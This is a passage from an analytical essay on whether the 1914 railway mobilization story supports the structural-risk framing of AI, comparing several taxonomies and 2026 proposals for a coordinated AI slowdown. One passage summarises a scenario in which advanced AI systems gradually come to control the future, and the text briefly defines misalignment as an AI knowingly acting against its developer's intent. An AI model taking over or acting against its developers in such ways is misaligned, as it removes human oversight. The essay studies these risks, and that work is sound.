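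Jervis describes a similar puzzle in his introduction to *New Light on 1914*. When he teaches the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who each act rationally end up worse off than if they had cooperated, a student occasionally asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" The same question applies to the payoffs in any model of July 1914, including the simple one below.

### One government that wants to strike

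In the structural argument's two-state example, both governments got their highest payoff when both waited. Suppose that state A's payoff for mobilizing while state B waits is 5 instead of 3. State A still has the slower railways, and state B's payoffs stay the same.

| | B waits | B mobilizes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4 for A, 4 for B | 0 for A, 3 for B |
| A mobilizes | 5 for A, 0 for B | 1 for A, 1 for B |

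Let *p* again be A's estimate of the chance that B will mobilize. Waiting is still worth 4 − 4*p* to A, but mobilizing is now worth 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Mobilizing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so no promise from B will persuade A to wait.

If B understands this, it expects A to mobilize and does the same, because mobilizing gives it 1 and waiting gives it 0. Only B acts out of fear, though an observer who saw only the two mobilization orders might think that both governments did. A mobilizes because it hopes to catch B unprepared, and it ends up with 1 when peace would have given it 4. Germany took a similar risk when it hoped that Russia would stand aside while Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia.

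Changing A's payoff back to 3 makes mutual waiting possible again. Changing B would not help in the same way, because A would be eager to mobilize even if B never did. The danger therefore comes mainly from one government's aims, and the case fails the counterfactual test. This is close to Copeland's view of 1914, with Germany as A and France and Russia as B.

Faster railways could still matter if B was unsure of A's aims. If B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A is aggressive and will mobilize, and that otherwise A will wait, then, as in the original example, B waits if the railways are slower but mobilizes if they are faster, perhaps against a neighbour that meant no harm. B's suspicion comes from A's possible aims, but with faster railways, less suspicion is enough to make B mobilize.

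The result changes again if both governments value a successful first move at 5. Each then mobilizes regardless of what it expects the other to do. Replacing either with a peaceful government does not prevent war, because the new government would see the other mobilizing and follow. The war is deliberate on both sides, yet it passes the counterfactual test. If Snyder is right that every continental power liked its chances in 1914, the real crisis may have somewhat resembled this case, although a government can think a year favourable for war and still prefer peace.

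### Whether the railways were misused

A German troop train that reached the frontier on schedule did what its planners intended. If misuse means using a technology against its designer's purpose, nobody misused the railways, even if some leader wanted the war from the start. But that definition is too narrow, because it would also exclude aggression with any weapon designed for that purpose.

The definitions used for AI depend instead on the user's purpose. Clarke and Whittlestone require that purpose to be malicious. If malice means wanting to hurt people for its own sake, hardly anyone in the July Crisis was malicious. Even the German leaders Fischer describes wanted power and accepted the deaths as necessary to get it. But if intending to kill people as a means also counts as malice, a leader who deliberately started a general war misused the railways, whatever he hoped to gain.

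Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of misuse covers unethical use more broadly, so a wrongful aim is enough. If Lieber is right, Germany clearly misused its railways, because its leaders started a war to dominate their neighbours. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's conduct, as Jarausch describes it, is harder to classify. In that account, he wanted Austria-Hungary to defeat Serbia, and Stevenson, whom Trachtenberg quotes, thinks Austria-Hungary had good grounds for making rigorous demands. Someone who regards a limited war against Serbia as justified might call the chancellor reckless without calling his aim wrongful.

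Knowing the likely result does not make the aim wrongful either. Nicholas probably knew that general mobilization would lead to war, but he ordered it to protect Serbia and to avoid leaving his own army unready. If Russia's support for Serbia was legitimate, he did not misuse the railways, though his decision may have been unwise.

Belgium is a clearer case. Under the German schedule, troops travelled to attack a neutral country that had not threatened Germany. That would not be right even if, as a defender of the plan could argue, Germany feared France and Russia and saw no other way to survive a war against both. Those motives might show only that Germany acted without malice.

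## What the AI argument loses if the railway story is wrong

If leaders chose the war, or if officers' planning mattered more than the trains did, the damage to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument about AI depends on what they needed the railway example for. An example can show that something is possible, make an idea clear, or give evidence of how often something happens, and a disputed example can still do some of these things.

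### Possibility, clarity and frequency

The AI argument needs the least historical support when it claims only that such an effect is possible. In the invented two-state example, faster railways led a government to mobilize when it would otherwise have waited, although its aims and suspicions had not changed. That result doesn't depend on what happened in 1914. A real case would add evidence that governments sometimes face such payoffs, and parts of the record still provide some. German leaders feared Russia's new railway lines, and the German plan needed troops at Liège within days. Both facts hold whether or not those leaders wanted war, so railways did change what governments feared and what they could gain by hurrying. It is still uncertain whether these changes caused a war that nobody was using the railways to start.

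A story can also explain an idea without being true, provided readers know it may not be. But they also tend to remember its lesson, which for the timetable story is that leaders in a crisis need more time. According to Jervis, British leaders in the 1930s misjudged Hitler partly because of a similar belief about 1914. Readers who know the historians' objections may also reject the idea along with the example.

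The railway story would be poor evidence for Zwetsloot and Dafoe's word "often" even if every historian accepted the story. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 40 per cent of important technologies have done serious harm in this way or that only 5 per cent have. If a technology picked at random turned out to be a clear case, the reader should become about 89 per cent confident in the higher figure. But nobody picked railways at random. Someone looking for a clear case among a hundred technologies would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding one even if the true share were 5 per cent. Finding one should therefore barely change the reader's confidence in either figure, and losing the railway example would barely weaken the claim.

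### A perspective or a category

How much the AI argument loses also depends on what 1914 is meant to illustrate. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone argue that structure is mainly a perspective an analyst can take on any risk. For instance, researchers may release language models because publishing helps their reputations, and other people may then use the models to spread misinformation. The paper treats this as misuse with structural causes.

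On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. Clarke and Whittlestone would ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it.

The three readings of 1914 can all be partly true. Rivalry gave the German general staff a reason to want a fast plan, the staff kept only one plan, and Bethmann Hollweg gambled despite the danger. If the war needed all three, removing any one would have prevented it, and nobody could divide the responsibility into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

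If structural risk is a separate category, however, whether 1914 belongs in it depends on how we explain the war. If the war came from pressure on every government, it would qualify. If it came from one general staff's failure to prepare alternatives, it would belong with organizational failures. If one government started it for its own ends, it would be misuse under the 2019 article's broad definition.

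Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the railways to show that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves something out. To prove this, they needed a harm with no misuse or malfunction in it. If leaders chose the war, they lose that proof, because a defender of the division could reply that 1914 was German misuse with complications. A case that mixes misuse with structural causes might still fit their description of structure as a perspective, but it would not prove that the division has a gap. Their advice to look at incentives still holds, because it applies to a deliberate war too.

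Clarke and Whittlestone offer other examples that could fill the gap. In one, companies and armed forces hand more and more decisions to advanced AI because they cannot otherwise stay competitive, until the systems control the future. Nobody in that scenario is malicious or incompetent, but it has not happened. In the comments below the post, one of its authors later doubted that the categories were worth the trouble, and wrote that bad outcomes can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a complicated mixture.

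### Krueger, Shah and the question of blame

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to the division for another reason, arguing that both words give a false picture of who is responsible. To him, "accident" suggests an unpredictable event and so excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the result. He thought almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He considered most extinction-level risk from AI to be structural, like climate change.

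Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the words can have the opposite effect. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounded to Shah much more as if no particular person or organization had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better. He worried that without the term, people would tell developers to be more careful and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

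Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, described a case that resembles the popular account of 1914. Two countries at war each use an advanced AI to win, and together the systems kill everyone. Each system does what its generals want, and Byrnes was reluctant to call either side's conduct misuse. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended that outcome, because intentions are incomplete specifications. The general staffs of 1914 likewise specified where their own trains should go, but not what would happen when every army's trains ran at once.

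Krueger illustrated his post with a slide on legal notions of culpability, adapted from Henry Ashton. The discussion under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five levels, and most have a plausible match in the July Crisis.

| Legal level | What the person knew or wanted | Possible match in 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | German leaders as Fischer and Lieber describe them |
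| Oblique intent | Knew that the harm would follow as a side effect | A leader who mobilized for defence, certain that it meant war |
| Recklessness | Knew that it might follow | Bethmann Hollweg, as Jarausch describes him |
| Negligence | Should have known that it might follow | Russian ministers who announced a partial mobilization without checking that a plan existed |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Hard to apply to any of the main decision-makers |

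The scale measures what a person knew and wanted, not whether someone else in the same office would have done the same thing. If two governments both want to strike first, each is fully to blame, yet replacing either would not prevent the war. A risk can therefore be structural even when everyone involved is to blame, so calling a risk structural need not excuse anyone.

### Kilian's classes and Google DeepMind's definition

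Later writers have tried to define structural risk more exactly. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divided it into three classes:

- **Antecedent structural causes.** Existing pressures or norms lead people to handle AI dangerously, as when a company releases an untested model because of competition.
- **Antecedent AI system causes.** AI changes the surroundings in which people act, for example by making nuclear forces easier to find.
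- **Deleterious feedback loops.** Companies cut corners to stay ahead, governments invest more in AI for national security, and the extra investment speeds up the companies' race.

Kilian added the loops to a scheme that otherwise follows Clarke's. They fit 1914 better than the timetable story does, given Germany's well-documented alarm at Russian railway building. Kilian concedes that deciding which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

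Kilian calls structural risk a distinct category but later writes that it may be clearer as a perspective. His example from the First World War is Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare, which he says all sides had considered unthinkable. The German government chose it deliberately. If that counts as a structural case, a deliberate choice in Berlin in 1914 need not disqualify the railway example.

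Google DeepMind's definition is closer to the counterfactual test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-wrote, sets out the company's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of tasks. It lists structural risks alongside misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent). It defines structural risks as harms that arise between several people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented.

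They later describe structural risks differently, as ones in which no human or AI intends the harm and the causes develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. A war that several governments all wanted would fit the earlier definition but not this one. The July Crisis lasted days, so it fits the later definition only if its causes include the planning and railway building that staffs had done over the preceding years.

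Shah and colleagues define misuse narrowly. The user must act against the developer's intent, which excludes a general staff using its own railway schedule. If a different chancellor would have kept the peace, the war was not structural either, so it falls into none of their four risk areas. They allow for such cases by saying that the areas do not cover everything. This gap would matter for AI if a company or government built a system and then used it to do harm.

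The paper groups risks by the kind of remedy they need, and it leaves out structural risks because these often call for new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone.

### Five examples compared

If the railway story is wrong, some of the other examples that writers have used alongside it or in its place may support the AI argument instead, though they have different weaknesses.

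| Example | Did the technology work as intended? | Was anyone malicious? | Does it pass the counterfactual test? | Is the history settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways in 1914 | Yes | Disputed, above all for Germany | Yes if all governments felt the same pressure, no if one government's aims were decisive | No |
| Combustion engine | Yes | Not for sprawl or climate change, but some leaders used it for conquest | Yes for sprawl and climate change, doubtful for conquest | Mostly |
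| Fossil fuels | Yes | Few people wanted the harm, though some sellers knew of it | Yes | Yes, for the effect on the climate |
| Uber crash | No, it never correctly identified the pedestrian | No | Partly: an attentive operator might have prevented this crash, but others could have lapsed in the same way | Largely, after an official investigation |
| Nuclear forces that can no longer hide | Yes, in the scenario | Not necessarily | Depends on how many states could find them | There is no history yet |

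Fossil fuels are the strongest replacement for showing that a working technology has done great harm without anyone wanting it. The nuclear scenario includes the fear of acting second, which fossil fuels lack. But if only one state could track its rivals' submarines, it could remove much of the danger by choosing not to, and the scenario would fail the test. If four or five states could do so, one state's restraint would achieve less.

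*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, uses the fossil fuel industry to show how hard an industry can be to control once it exists, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation. Even in this example, particular companies are defending the structure at that stage, and changing their behaviour might make some difference.

The railways were attractive as an example because they offered a completed historical case in which fear of a rival seemed to force a quick decision. None of the other four examples offers that. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could combine a settled case of harm with a hypothetical case of time pressure, which would be more accurate but would take more than three sentences.

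### What each reading would recommend

*TASRA* points out that a taxonomy based on whether the day of the month is a prime number would cover every case but help nobody. Critch and Russell therefore judge a taxonomy by whether it reveals new risks or suggests useful interventions. By this standard, the interpretation of 1914 matters a great deal, because a government that acted on the wrong interpretation could make things worse.

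If every government feared mobilizing second, the remedy was mutual limits and more time to decide, such as an agreement to give notice before calling up reservists. In the two-state example with faster railways, a government waits only if it thinks the chance that its neighbour will mobilize is below one in seven. If such an agreement raised the payoff for being caught waiting from −2 to 0, the government would wait whenever it thought that chance was below one in three.

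Agreements of this kind are difficult. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them, and the political means to punish violations. Monitoring might have been manageable in 1914, since rivals usually detected secret preparations within 18 hours. Agreeing on the lines would have been harder, because Germany relied on speed and had the most to lose from a delay.

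If the general staffs had left out options that their governments wanted, a government could have remedied this by ordering a second plan and an outside review, without any rival's approval. But such a review is of limited use if the danger comes from how several organizations react to one another. Critch and Russell likewise think that auditing individual AI companies will not be enough, and that regulators will eventually need to see how AI systems interact across the world.

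If leaders chose war, more time might only have helped them prepare for it. In the example of a government that wants to strike, the payoff for being caught waiting is already 0, and the government still mobilizes. A penalty worth more than 1 would stop it. That penalty could come from a stronger opposing alliance or from colleagues able to remove or punish a reckless minister. But a neighbour that threatens the penalty by readying its own army may frighten a government that only wanted security, and so cause the war it was trying to deter.

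Someone who treats structure as a perspective can recommend a mixture of these remedies. They would have to combine them carefully, because a mutual limit may forbid the readiness that deters an aggressor.

### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

A similar disagreement about remedies ran through the 2026 debate over AI. In June the AI company Anthropic suggested that a worldwide slowdown in developing the most powerful systems would probably be good. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic thought one company slowing down by itself could even reduce safety if less cautious developers carried on. Fortune (2026) quoted an earlier remark by Anthropic's chief science officer,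 Jared Kaplan, that stopping training unilaterally "wouldn't actually help anyone".

These statements do rest on the structural claim because, according to them, changing one developer's behaviour would leave the risk at least as high as before. Anthropic's remedy was structural too. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the proposal to arms control and quoted Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown needed several well-resourced companies in several countries. Days later, OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate slowing development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

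Employees of the leading companies used more careful language in a July open letter, which had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

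Pressure not to stop does not imply that stopping would make no difference, since a company might lose a fortune by stopping and still make the world much safer. The letter asserts only that the pressure exists. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that survival required coordination because nobody was willing to stop alone, but that claim also concerns willingness, not what one company's restraint would achieve.

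The same distinction applies to the comparison in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, one player's restraint can change the result considerably, but the benefit goes to the other player, and neither would hold back even if sure that the other would. Many people in the AI companies, however, seem to want to slow down if everyone else does. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

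If the companies mean this, their position is closer to the two-state railway example, in which each side waits once it is sure enough that the other will. Verification might then be most of what an agreement needs. If they are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, each would be tempted to cheat, and an agreement would also need penalties.

The effect of one company's restraint depends first on its lead. If its rivals kept up their pace, a leading company that stopped would delay the frontier by roughly the time its closest rival needed to catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reasoned similarly about countries. He thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so international coordination was probably necessary. He still favoured pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly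 to show China that the offer of a deal was serious.

Restraint can also influence rivals. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a pause in which one company stops research on new capabilities, moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes if the others do not follow. Resuming limits how much the company loses if it was wrong about its rivals. The pause also tests the structural claim, because a company has to hold back to find out whether others would join it.

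Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on the structural claim for some measures and rejected it for others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September. Anthropic would take the first alone, giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'. This resembles the outside review that might have helped in Berlin. The other two steps are mutual limits on the pace of development, which would need coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

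By November, Amodei was arguing that one careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice gave that reason to the companies they turned down, which then became much more interested in the practice. He still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. These positions are compatible if rivals gain from copying a practice that attracts staff but lose money by copying a halt. One developer's example could then affect how companies build AI much more than whether they build it.

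Some critics thought the companies were using competition as an excuse. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." This applies the deliberate-choice reading of 1914 to AI. The article also quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Both can be right, since a company may be free to stop but achieve little by doing so.

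In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, regulation shapes the incentives, so nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Binding outside rules could make companies accountable and relieve the pressure on all of them at once.

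Even a voluntary agreement would probably need government involvement. Felstead (2026) warned on Lawfare that antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei also expected some forms of coordination to need government support.

None of these arguments depends on the railway story. Their strength depends on how close the companies are to one another, whether inspectors can verify a slowdown, and whether rivals respond to restraint. There is a little evidence on the last point. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with its outside evaluators, and that a White House accord had since recommended similar steps across the industry. He did not show that Anthropic's decision led to the recommendation, and a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by stopping.
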